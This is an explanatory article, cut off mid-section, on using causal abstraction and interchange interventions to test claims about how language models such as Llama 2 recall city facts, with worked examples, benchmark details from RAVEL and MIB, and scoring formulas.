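# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of claims about how language models recall facts

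## What a claim about recall says, and what is needed to test it

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing claims about how a neural network arrives at its output. For example, a language model, a network that continues a text one piece of a word at a time, answers "Europe" when given the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The internal steps that lead from the mention of Paris to this answer are the network's recall mechanism. To test a claim about that mechanism, a researcher writes the claim as a small causal model with named variables, swaps the matching piece of the network's internal state between two prompts, and counts how often the network then gives the answer that the small model predicts. The swap is called an interchange intervention.

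Suppose someone claims that a particular activation, a list of numbers from the middle of the computation, holds the continent of Paris. Continent is one attribute of Paris, where an attribute is any property of an entity that someone can ask for in a prompt. The claim has three parts. First, the numbers must differ between European and Asian cities in a way that reveals the continent. Second, the network must use this information, so that different numbers in the same place would have led to a different answer. Third, the continent must be separable from the other attributes of Paris, so that a researcher can change it while the country stays France and the language stays French.

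Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) illustrate their test with this same prompt in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating the attributes of one entity. They run the network on "Paris is in the continent of" but replace the chosen part of the activation with its value from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the network uses the swapped part to answer. They then make the same swap on "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French", the swapped part carries the continent but not the language, and if it is "Japanese", the part carries both.

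Separability is the hardest part of the claim to establish. Replacing the whole activation will probably produce "Asia", but this is weak evidence about continents in particular, because the swap replaces everything the activation held about Paris with information about Tokyo. A city's country also determines its continent, so a network could store only the country and work out the continent in a later step. The activation would then hold no separate continent to swap. A failure to separate two facts is therefore informative too. In Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, Huang and colleagues could separate language from continent, but none of the five supervised methods they tried could separate country from language.

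### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama 2 splits "Paris" so that its last token is "is". It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and each layer of the network then updates these vectors in turn. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation vector. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

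Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head at the final token can take in something from the vector at "Paris". An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately and transforms what is already there. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, leaving out some normalisation steps, the vector at token *i* after layer *ℓ* is

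$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where *a* is the contribution of the attention heads and *m* that of the MLP. Whatever one layer passes to the next at a given token goes through this sum, which makes it a convenient place to intervene: the researcher need not know beforehand which component supplied the continent.

In these models, a token cannot attend to later tokens. In "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" therefore cannot depend on the word "continent", and it would be the same if the prompt asked for the country instead. If the network is to answer from this vector, the vector must already contain the information needed to answer many possible questions, which is why the attributes of one entity end up in the same vector.

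Each of the 4,096 numbers is called a neuron, and most neurons do not represent a single concept such as the continent or the language. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to several distinct concepts and affects behaviour connected with each. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must share neurons. This is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In the residual stream, a feature may also lie along any direction, not just that of a single neuron, because no operation there treats the individual coordinates as special.

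Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and later layers compute the continent from their sum and the language from their difference. Paris is (3, 1) and Tokyo is (2, 6). Copying Tokyo's first number into Paris gives (2, 1), whose sum and difference match neither city. Giving Paris Tokyo's continent while keeping its own language requires a sum of 8 and a difference of 2, which means changing both numbers to get (5, 3). The continent can therefore be swapped without affecting the language, but only if the researcher has found that the sum and difference are the right coordinates.

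### Why reading information out is not enough

The older way to support a claim about an activation is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes activation vectors as input. To test whether activations encode a city's continent, one would collect the vectors at the last token of a few thousand city names, label each with its continent, fit a linear classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the continent can be read from the activation, which more or less establishes that the information is present. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information or whether it is separable from other information in the activation.

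A probe's success does not establish even that a property is present in a vector, because the probe can succeed by using a correlated property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that may rely on the identity of the word and get the category as a by-product. Similarly, a continent probe can score well on vectors that encode only the country.

It is well documented that a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the rate of chance, on trials where the model had just given a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found mismatches between what a probe can read and what affects the output in both directions, though in a small image model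 that counts objects. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches that contained an object, yet swapping those patches' activations between images changed nothing. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the same patches, but swapping them flipped the model's count from one to two, so a probe's poor accuracy doesn't prove that the model isn't using an activation.

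Evidence from a language model is less clean but more relevant. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Deleting 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13% of the model's true/false answers, compared with 1% for 16 random features and 6% for 16 that only the probe relied on. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. The features a probe weights most therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are not reliably the ones that drive it.

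To show that a network uses a piece of information, someone has to intervene by setting an internal value by hand, letting the rest of the network run as usual, and seeing whether the output changes. One can set a component's output to zero, add noise, or remove from the vector the direction that a probe relies on, which is called amnesic probing. Each shows whether something at that spot matters. But after a deletion, the answer may survive because the network also had the information in a second place, as Barez and colleagues point out, or it may become wrong because the network received values that never occur in normal operation.

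An interchange intervention replaces a value inside the network with one that the network itself produces on another prompt. This also allows a more exact prediction than deletion does. Deleting the network's value for Paris's continent should spoil the answer somehow, whereas replacing it with the value for Tokyo's continent should change the answer to "Asia" specifically. Probes are still useful for choosing where to intervene, because a large network has far too many places and combinations to test them all. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab describe using probes to pick the promising ones before testing them by intervention.

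### Where to look: the common account of factual recall

Work on recall usually starts from the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. In early and middle layers, the last token of the subject gathers attributes. Nearly half of the 50 words that its vector pointed to most strongly appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLP layers cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Next, information about the relation ("is in the continent of") reaches the final token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute that completes the prompt. In GPT-2, the eventual answer was the top word of an attention update in 68.2% of queries and of an MLP update in 31.3%. When the researchers stopped the final token from attending to the subject in the middle-to-upper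 layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) checked whether this account holds outside the GPT family, using 17 models and 100 correctly recalled facts for each. The GPT models and most of the LLaMA models fitted the account. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, early attention layers also contributed heavily at the subject's last token. Choe and colleagues conclude that attention contributes more than the MLPs there, but their numbers only partly support this. When they cut off the layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the measured effect fell by 84% for the MLP and by 8% for attention. They attribute the small drop for attention to information taking other routes around the blocked layer, and blocking five layers in a row did show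 a large effect. It is safer to conclude that early attention matters in Qwen alongside the MLPs. LLaMA-3.2-3B, however, also behaved like a Qwen model in the blocking experiment. No single design choice, from the size of the MLP to the tokenizer, explained the differences between models.

Newer work still treats the subject's last token as central but describes a more complicated recall process. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, froze the entity's vectors at each layer in turn to find the earliest layer from which the model still answered correctly. On average that was layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Several layers had to contribute, often with gaps between them, and for about four in five facts a different set of layers also worked. They call it simplistic to say that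 facts are stored in specific MLP layers.

In one of their experiments, they supplied the finished vector from that point onwards but fed the earlier layers a different entity. The right answer did not appear in 44.5% of cases in LLaMA and 56% in Qwen. Later tokens had evidently picked up information from the entity before the vector was complete. A swap at a single layer can therefore fail even if the attribute is there, because part of the information has already moved to later tokens.

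Information can also reach the final token without passing through the subject. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models. The year affected the answer through the vector at the subject's last token and by a direct route to the final token. The models used both routes for most queries.

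This evidence suggests starting a test of a claim about the continent of Paris in the residual stream at the last token of "Paris", at a layer that must be found for each model. It does not show that the continent can be separated from other facts about Paris there. Blocking attention to the subject blocks access to the country and the language as well as the continent, and a vector that encodes many words related to Paris may hold them in any arrangement.

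### The steps of the test

1. State the hypothesis as a high-level model, a small causal model with named variables, and propose an alignment: a place and a set of features in the network for each variable.
2. Choose pairs of prompts that the network answers correctly. The base prompt is the one whose answer counts, and the source prompt supplies the replacement value. Include base prompts about attributes that should stay the same.
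3. Make the swap by running the network on the base prompt with the chosen representation set to its value on the source prompt.
4. Score it. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model gives under the matching swap.
5. Search for better features if whole vectors or single neurons mix several attributes, and score those on prompts that played no part in the search.
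6. Read the result, including the ways in which a high score can mislead.
7. Revise the high-level model or the alignment, and run the test again.

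## Stating the recall hypothesis and choosing prompts that can refute it

A hypothesis about recall can fail a test only if it predicts a definite answer for every swap in advance. The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which compares methods for locating variables inside networks, includes such a hypothesis for facts about cities. Its city prompts come from RAVEL and cover country, continent and language.

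### The high-level model for city facts

The model has six variables:

- $T$ is the text of the prompt, such as "Paris is in the continent of".
- $Q$ is the attribute that the prompt asks for: country, continent or language.
- $A_{Ctry}$, $A_{Cont}$ and $A_{Lang}$ are the country, continent and language of the city in the prompt. In RAVEL they have 158, 6 and 159 possible values.
- $O$ is the answer.

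Each variable except $T$ has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from other variables. The mechanism of $Q$ works out from the text which attribute the prompt asks for. The mechanisms of the three attribute variables find the city in the text and look it up in a table, which gives France, Europe and French for Paris. The output then picks the attribute in question:

$$O = \begin{cases} A_{Ctry} & \text{if } Q = \text{country} \\ A_{Cont} & \text{if } Q = \text{continent} \\ A_{Lang} & \text{if } Q = \text{language} \end{cases}$$

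All three attribute variables depend on the text, and none depends on another. Setting $A_{Cont}$ to Asia therefore leaves the country as France and the language as French, even though no city in France is in Asia. A network could easily differ from the causal model here.

To predict the result of a swap, the researcher runs this small model on the Tokyo prompt, then runs it on the Paris prompt with $A_{Cont}$ fixed to its value from the Tokyo run. The predicted answer is "Asia" if the Paris prompt asks for the continent, and Paris's own value if it asks for anything else. Huang and colleagues label every pair of prompts in RAVEL by the same rule.

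The hypothesis also needs an alignment between the causal model's variables and parts of the network. The text corresponds to the network's input and the answer to its output, so the researcher has to find a location and a set of features only for the attribute variables, for example a few directions in the residual stream at the last token of "Paris". $Q$ can be left unaligned, in which case the hypothesis implies that the network represents the question somewhere, without specifying where. The causal model covers only facts that the network learned in training, since a network could simply copy a fact stated in the prompt.

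### Three rival models

Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that interchange intervention accuracy uses only the high-level model's output under the swap, not its variables or mechanisms. Two high-level models that give the same answers on the chosen prompts therefore get the same score, however much they differ internally. The researcher has to write down the plausible rival models and look for swaps on which they predict different outputs.

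One rival hypothesis about city facts has a single variable for the city's identity. On this hypothesis, the network passes on only that the city is, say, Paris, and later layers look up whatever the prompt asks for. The site would not represent the continent separately, so a researcher could only swap the whole city there.

Another rival hypothesis is a chain in which the network works out the country from the city, then the continent and the language from the country. If so, changing the country would also change the continent and the language, but changing the continent after the network has computed it would affect only the continent.

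The site may instead hold an answer the network has already computed. In that case, the researcher has copied the word the network was about to produce on the source prompt, and the network will produce that word regardless of the base prompt.

The table shows what each model predicts when the base prompt is about Paris and the source prompt is about Tokyo.

| High-level model | Copied from Tokyo | Answer on country | Answer on continent | Answer on language |
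|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | nothing | France | Europe | French |
| Separate attributes | country | Japan | Europe | French |
| Separate attributes | continent | France | Asia | French |
| Separate attributes | language | France | Europe | Japanese |
| City identity | city | Japan | Asia | Japanese |
| Chain | country | Japan | Asia | Japanese |
| Chain | continent | France | Asia | French |
| Chain | language | France | Europe | Japanese |
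| Ready answer | answer to "Tokyo is in the continent of" | Asia | Asia | Asia |

Swapping the country distinguishes the chain model from the separate-attributes model, because the chain model predicts "Asia" and "Japanese" while the separate-attributes model predicts "Europe" and "French". Swapping only the continent does not, because the two models then predict the same answers to all three questions. A full-vector patch cannot distinguish the city-identity model from the separate-attributes model, because replacing all three attributes at once has the same effect as replacing the city.

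Swapping the city and swapping the country in a chain also give identical rows, so MIB's three questions cannot distinguish the two swaps. RAVEL has other attributes that can, such as latitude, which a city's country does not determine. Paris is at latitude 49 and Tokyo at 36. If the network gives Tokyo's latitude after a swap meant to change only the country, the swap has changed more than the country.

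The pure chain is also wrong about some cities. RAVEL's sample rows on Hugging Face list German as the language of Aarau, a Swiss city, but people in Geneva, which is also Swiss, mostly speak French. A network that gets both right cannot be deriving the language from the country alone. Aarau and Geneva are therefore a useful pair to test. Copying a variable that holds only the country from one to the other should change nothing, so if the language changes, the copied features hold something besides the country.

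### What a score for separate attributes presupposes

Suppose a network follows the chain exactly and a researcher has found its country variable without error. After the swap from Tokyo, the network answers "Japan" when asked for the country, which counts as correct. It answers "Asia" and "Japanese" to the other two questions, which count as wrong because the expected answers are "Europe" and "French". If half of the test pairs ask for the country, the score is about 50%, the same as for a swap that did nothing.

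The low score would correctly reflect that the country does not vary on its own in this network, but it could easily be mistaken for a failure to find the country. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, makes the same assumption. It describes the aim as convincing the network that Paris is in Japan while the language spoken there remains French. A network that infers language from country will not give both answers, however well the researcher chooses the features.

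The researcher can easily fix this by scoring the recorded answers from the country swap a second time, against the chain's row of the table. If the network answered "Japan", "Asia" and "Japanese" nearly every time, the chain explains the result and separate attributes do not, although city identity remains possible until the researcher also asks for the latitude. However, some methods train the features to leave the other attributes unchanged. Such training may steer the search away from the real country variable, so a fair test of the chain needs a new search that uses the chain's predictions as its target.

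Huang and colleagues chose attributes with different kinds of dependence between them, which helps in judging whether a chain is plausible. The country determines the continent, whereas a time zone makes the country predictable without determining it. Latitude and longitude are among the least correlated pairs, though their answers are numbers from the same range. If a method fails to separate country from continent, a chain is an obvious explanation. A chain is a much worse explanation if the method fails to separate latitude from longitude, because neither can be worked out from the other.

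Muratore and Mathis object to writing a full high-level model because it commits the researcher to an algorithm before anyone has studied the network, and the score then uses only the algorithm's outputs. They propose a shorter specification, a "semantic program", which lists the possible answers and gives a rule for what a swap should do to them. For cities, the answer should change to the source city's value if the base prompt asks for the targeted attribute, and otherwise stay the same. The expected values come from the network's own probabilities, so the method needs no table of correct answers.

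They are right that this is enough to compute a score, but their rule for cities makes the same predictions as the separate-attributes model, so it rests on the same assumption, which is now harder to see. Writing out the variables and mechanisms is more work, but it lets the researcher see that a country swap is the test that would reveal the chain.

### The prompts in RAVEL and MIB

RAVEL has five types of entity, and every entity has a value for each attribute of its type. The last column of the table gives the smaller set that Huang and colleagues used for their experiments on Llama 2 7B.

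| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Kept for Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 | 800 cities, 90 templates |
| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 laureates, 60 templates |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 verbs, 40 templates |
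| Physical object | biological category, colour, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 objects, 40 templates |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 occupations, 30 templates |

A template is a prompt with a gap for the entity. Some are plain sentences, and others are formatted like a data file with fields for the city and its continent. Both kinds come with and without worked examples before the question. RAVEL also includes neutral sentences from Wikipedia, which mention a city without prompting the model for any of its attributes.

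The downloadable version is larger. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL* repeats the count of 3,552 cities but lists 4,137 city rows, possibly because cities that share a name have separate rows. It also lists 1,211 city templates, including the Wikipedia sentences. Two papers that both report using "RAVEL" may therefore have drawn on different numbers of cities.

MIB uses only one of the five entity types and three of that type's six attributes. Muratore and Mathis report results on this subset for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with swaps at every layer and at two token positions. Half of the test pairs query the attribute being swapped.

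### Keeping only what the network knows

The high-level model has the correct continent for every city, but the network may have some wrong. Suppose the network places Pilibhit, a city in India, in Africa. Copying its representation of Pilibhit's continent into a prompt about Paris should then produce "Africa". The high-level model outputs "Asia", so the swap is scored as a failure even though it did what the researcher intended. Researchers therefore usually keep only prompts that the network answers correctly before any swap.

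The rule has to cover the source city too. A neutral sentence such as "Tokyo is a large city" has no right answer to check, so the researcher must ask about Tokyo with other prompts. Huang and colleagues handled this by keeping the cities on which Llama 2 7B was most accurate across all templates, and the templates on which it was most accurate across all cities. The model answered 97.1% of the remaining city prompts correctly. Its errors on the rest probably lower the score of even a perfect set of features by a few points.

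This filter also narrows the claim to 800 of the original 3,552 cities, the ones on which the network is most accurate. A good result on them is weak evidence about obscure cities, where the network might predict the country from the spelling of the name.

The filter seems to matter less for the prompts on which a method learns its features. Muratore and Mathis tested this on a multiple-choice task from MIB. Gemma-2-2B answered 383 of the 440 training prompts correctly, and training on all 440 rather than those 383 lowered their method's score by 0.9 points. Qwen-2.5-0.5B answered 360 correctly, and training on all 440 lowered the score by 1.8 points, less than the variation between repeated runs. They computed all these scores on filtered test pairs, so the experiment gives no reason to relax filtering for the test.

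Ambiguous names need a separate check. The Netherlands and the United States both have a city called Amsterdam, so a network that answers "North America" when asked for Amsterdam's continent is not necessarily wrong. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (2026) describes removing every city name that has more than one value for the attribute being tested, and merging duplicate entries.

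### Pairs that cannot fail

If the researcher copies the continent from a prompt about Brussels into one about Paris, the high-level model predicts "Europe", which the network would have output anyway. The pair therefore counts as a success even if the researcher swapped features that have nothing to do with continents.

Two cities can share the answer to one question and differ on another. According to the rows on Hugging Face, Abidjan is in Africa, in Ivory Coast, and its language is French. Pairing it with Paris is a good way to test whether a swap changes the continent, but it can't show whether the same swap leaves the language alone, because the expected answer would be "French" even if the language had moved along with the continent. Shared answers can also hide that a network derives the continent from the country. Copying the country of Berlin into Paris changes the country to Germany,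 but such a network will still answer "Europe". A test set made up of European cities would therefore make country and continent look separate in a network that cannot separate them.

City pairs that happen to share an answer can raise scores enough to matter. Muratore and Mathis tested a randomly chosen set of directions on MIB's city pairs. At the best layer, it scored 62% for continent in both networks, 51% for country, and 55% or 57% for language, depending on the network. A swap that changes no answers would get 50% from the half of the pairs whose answers should stay the same, and the rest from pairs in the other half where both cities share an answer. If the random swaps did leave the answers alone, then about 24% of the pairs that test for a change of continent had two cities on the same continent, compared with about 2% for country and 10 to 14% for language. This is roughly what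 one would expect with six continents and more than 150 countries. A continent score of 65% is therefore much less impressive than a country score of 65%.

MIB contains an extreme case outside factual recall. In one of its tasks, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The high-level model has one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for which name it is. Muratore and Mathis found that making no swap scored 33.3% on the position variable. It scored 100% on the name variable, because changing that variable never changes the expected answer, so no set of features could have scored higher. MIB scores this task by the difference between the network's preferences for the two names, which can change even when the answer does not.

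It is better to keep some pairs with matching values and count them separately as a check for damage, although discarding them all is the simplest fix. If copying the continent of Brussels changes an answer that was already "Europe", the swap has disturbed more than the continent.

### What the source prompt should ask

The source prompt determines whether a test can distinguish a model that represents Tokyo's continent and language separately from one that has already worked out the answer to the prompt. If both prompts ask for the continent, the model should output "Asia" after the swap in either case. If the source prompt asks for Tokyo's language instead, swapping the continent should still produce "Asia" if the attributes are separate, but "Japanese" if the swapped activations hold the answer to the source prompt.

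In "Paris is in the continent of", the vector at "Paris" cannot contain an already selected answer, because the question comes after the city. But some RAVEL templates put the question first, as in "city to country: Toronto is in Canada. Paris is in". Here the network could have begun to select the country by the time it reaches "Paris". It certainly could have done so by the final token of any prompt. Researchers who use such templates, or who swap at the final token, need source prompts about a different attribute.

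This problem occurs in MIB's multiple-choice task. The network chooses among four labelled options, and the high-level model has a variable for the position of the correct one. Muratore and Mathis labelled the options with letters in the source prompt and digits in the base prompt, then copied the source prompt's whole activation vector at the final token in layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B into the base run. In 44% of 150 pairs, the network answered with the letter from the source prompt, which was not a label in the base prompt. If both prompts had used the same labels, many of these copied answers would have looked like evidence for a position variable.

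Neutral source sentences avoid the problem, since there is no answer to copy. They also test the hypothesis more strongly. If features from "Tokyo is a large city" change the network's answer for Paris's continent to Asia, the network must have had Tokyo's continent available without any request for it. However, a sentence from Wikipedia may mention Japan before Tokyo, and the vector at "Tokyo" may then contain information that the network took from the sentence instead of recalling it. RAVEL allows both kinds of source prompt, and it makes sense to report their results separately.

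### How many answers should change

Every test set contains pairs on which the answer should change and pairs on which it should stay the same, and their proportion determines how high a worthless swap can score. Barring coincidences, a swap that changes nothing is right whenever the answer should stay the same, and a swap that replaces the whole city is right whenever the answer should change.

If a researcher drew base prompts evenly from RAVEL's six city attributes, only one in six would ask for the targeted attribute, so an intervention that changed nothing would score 83%. In MIB, half the prompts ask for the targeted attribute and half ask for another, so an intervention that changes nothing and one that replaces everything both score 50%. Huang and colleagues also keep uneven groups from inflating the score, by scoring the two groups of pairs separately and averaging the results.

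The pairs used to learn features can follow a different proportion from the pairs used to test them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a search in Llama 3.1 8B for features tied to a city's language, in which pairs about language outnumbered pairs about the five other attributes by 5 to 1. This imbalance pushes the search towards features that change the language. The same proportion would be bad for a test. If the ratio applies to the other five attributes taken together, replacing the whole city would satisfy five pairs in six.

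### Testing on unseen cities and unseen templates

A method that learns which features to swap could fit only the cities it was trained on. RAVEL therefore divides the data in two ways, each with 50% for training, 25% for development and 25% for testing. The first divides the cities and uses the same templates in all three sets, and the second does the reverse. For Llama 2 7B, they give about 15,000 and 33,000 test pairs about cities, respectively.

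These divisions test different things, as results from probes show. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on vectors from layer 7 of Llama 2 7B. On new templates with familiar cities, the classifiers were 100% accurate for every city attribute, including latitude. On new cities, accuracy was 96% for continent, 78% for country, 60% for language and 18% for latitude. A classifier trained on a city can memorise its latitude without finding a general representation of latitude in the vector. Success on new templates shows that a result holds when the wording changes, but only success on new cities suggests that the features represent the attribute rather than a list of examples.

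Neither division holds out cities and templates at once, so a researcher who wants to claim both kinds of generality needs a test set with new cities in new templates. RAVEL also divides its cities at random, so Lyon may be in the training data when Paris is in the test set. The features could then work for Paris because they fit France, which is a particular concern when the rival hypothesis is a chain that starts from the country. Holding out every city in some countries would remove this possibility for continent and for widely spoken languages. For example, if every city in Ivory Coast were held out, French and Africa would still occur in the training data.

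## Making the swap and scoring it

Each trial of the test consists of two matching swaps, one in the network and one in the high-level model. For Paris and Tokyo, the researcher sets a few features of the network's activation at "Paris" to their values at "Tokyo", and sets the variable $A_{Cont}$ in the high-level model to its value for Tokyo. The trial succeeds if the network and the high-level model then give the same answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed this way of testing a network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where their simplest example is a network that adds three numbers.

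### The swap at both levels

The swap in the high-level model is the same calculation already used to predict answers. With $A_{Cont}$ fixed at its value for Tokyo, the small model outputs "Asia" for Paris's continent and still outputs "French" for its language.

The network swap has four steps:

1. Run the network on the source prompt and save the activation vector at the last token of "Tokyo" in the chosen layer.
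2. Run the network on the base prompt up to that layer and take the vector at the last token of "Paris".
3. Convert both vectors into features, copy the chosen features from Tokyo's vector into Paris's, and convert the result back.
4. Put the new vector in the place of the old one, let the remaining layers run, and record the answer.

The two city names are rarely at the same position in their prompts, so the researcher matches the tokens by role. The conversion in step 3 uses a featurizer, an invertible map that expresses a vector in new coordinates. It must be invertible because the later layers take vectors in the original coordinates.

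If the features are directions in the space of activations, step 3 comes down to one formula. In a slightly rearranged form of the version that Huang and colleagues use, it is

$$h' = h_{base} + W^\top W\,(h_{source} - h_{base})$$

The rows of $W$ are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ keeps the part that lies along these directions and removes the rest. The formula therefore moves Paris's vector towards Tokyo's only along the chosen directions. If $W$ contains every direction, the result is Tokyo's vector, so the swap is a full-vector patch.

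### A swap worked by hand

We can try this on the earlier two-number activation, where Paris is (3, 1) and Tokyo is (2, 6). Suppose the later layers read the continent along the axis $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and output "Asia" if the coordinate is above 3.5 and "Europe" otherwise. They read the language along $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ and output "French" if the coordinate is below 0 and "Japanese" otherwise.

Paris's continent coordinate is $(3+1)/\sqrt2 = 2.83$ and its language coordinate is $(-3+1)/\sqrt2 = -1.41$, so the network outputs "Europe" and "French". Tokyo's coordinates are 5.66 and 2.83, which give "Asia" and "Japanese".

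To swap the continent, the researcher first subtracts Paris from Tokyo, $(2,6)-(3,1) = (-1,5)$. Replacing both numbers with their average gives the part of this difference along the continent axis, (2, 2). Adding (2, 2) to Paris gives (5, 3), which has Tokyo's continent coordinate, 5.66, and Paris's language coordinate, −1.41, so the network now answers "Asia" and "French".

| What the researcher copies from Tokyo | New vector | Continent coordinate | Language coordinate | Answers |
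|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (3, 1) | 2.83 | −1.41 | Europe, French |
| continent axis | (5, 3) | 5.66 | −1.41 | Asia, French |
| language axis | (0, 4) | 2.83 | 2.83 | Europe, Japanese |
| first neuron | (2, 1) | 2.12 | −0.71 | Europe, French |
| second neuron | (3, 6) | 6.36 | 2.12 | Asia, Japanese |
| full vector | (2, 6) | 5.66 | 2.83 | Asia, Japanese |

Neither neuron works as a continent feature, because copying the first changes neither answer and copying the second changes both. A researcher who asked only about the continent would see "Asia" after three of these swaps and could not tell which was right. In a real network, the researcher does not know the axes beforehand and has to search for them, usually by training.

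### The alignment and the condition it has to meet

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the current version of the theory. Its alignment has two parts. The first assigns each high-level variable a set of features that doesn't overlap with any other variable's set. Features that belong to no variable go into a leftover set, which in a language model contains nearly all features. The second part translates feature values into values of the high-level variables. In the example, a continent coordinate above 3.5 translates to Asia and a language coordinate below 0 to French.

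Researchers don't write down such thresholds for a language model, but take the translation from the prompts. The features' value on the Tokyo prompt counts as "Asia" because the high-level model gives Asia for Tokyo. This fails if two prompts produce the same feature values but the high-level model assigns them different values of the variable. If Athens and Tokyo had identical continent features, for instance, no translation could be right for both, and the alignment would be wrong. Feature values that no prompt produces have no translation, so researchers can interpret only swaps between prompts, not arbitrary settings of the features.

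An alignment is correct if swapping and translating give the same result in either order. Take the continent axis. Swapping in the network gives (5, 3), which translates to Asia and French. Translating first gives Europe and French for Paris, and Asia and Japanese for Tokyo, and swapping the continent in the high-level model then gives Asia and French again. In symbols, the condition is

$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_{i}) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

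where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates network states into values of the high-level variables, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the state of the high-level model after the matching intervention.

Suppose a researcher aligns the continent with the second neuron and the language with the first. After the swap, the vector is (3, 6). The first neuron still has Paris's value of 3, which translates to French, so the high-level model predicts "French" for the question about language. But the later layers compute the language from both neurons and answer "Japanese". The mistake is visible only in the answer, because the translated values inside the network look correct.

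### Exact and approximate abstraction

The high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network if the condition holds for every intervention that the alignment covers and for every high-level variable. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that meets this standard. It takes two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or differ in both. With three shapes and four places there are only 81 inputs, so they could check all 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and all 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The condition held for all of them.

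Testing every pair of prompts is impractical for a language model. The 800 cities and 90 templates that Huang and colleagues kept for Llama 2 7B make 72,000 prompts and about 5 billion pairs. They ran 1,000 swaps in 20 seconds on one graphics processor, and at that speed the full test would take more than three years. The test would also be of little use, because a single failure rules out exact abstraction and a trained network will almost certainly produce one.

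Approximate abstraction replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. The researcher has to choose how to compare the two results of a swap, which swaps to include and how often, and how to combine the comparisons. For interchange intervention accuracy, each comparison is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, and the score is the average. In a form close to the one that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, it is

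$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{F\leftarrow s}(b) = \mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs of a base prompt $b$ and a source prompt $s$, $X$ is the variable, and $F$ is the set of features aligned with it. The arrow means the variable or features take the value they have on the source prompt. If the base and source are always the same prompt, the swap changes nothing and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy.

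Other choices would give the same network different scores. For example, an earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues, which Geiger and colleagues discuss, uses the worst result instead of the average. A hypothesis that fails on 1% of the pairs would then get the lowest possible score, even though its IIA is 99%. The theory sets no threshold above which a high-level model counts as correct. Researchers can choose one, and the right choice depends on what the explanation is for.

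IIA is also weaker than exact abstraction because it compares only answers. Under the chain hypothesis, the network works out the continent from the country. If the researcher copies the country features for Japan into the prompt about Paris, exact abstraction requires the features aligned with the continent to change to a value that translates to Asia. IIA requires only the answer "Asia", which the network might reach without those features. A researcher who wants to test the link between country and continent should also record the continent features after the country swap.

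### Cause, Isolation and Disentangle

Huang and colleagues give separate scores to the answers that should change and the answers that should stay the same. The Cause score is the share of swaps that give the source entity's value when the prompt asks for the targeted attribute $A$:

$$\text{Cause}(A) = P(\text{answer} = A_{source} \mid \text{the prompt asks for } A)$$

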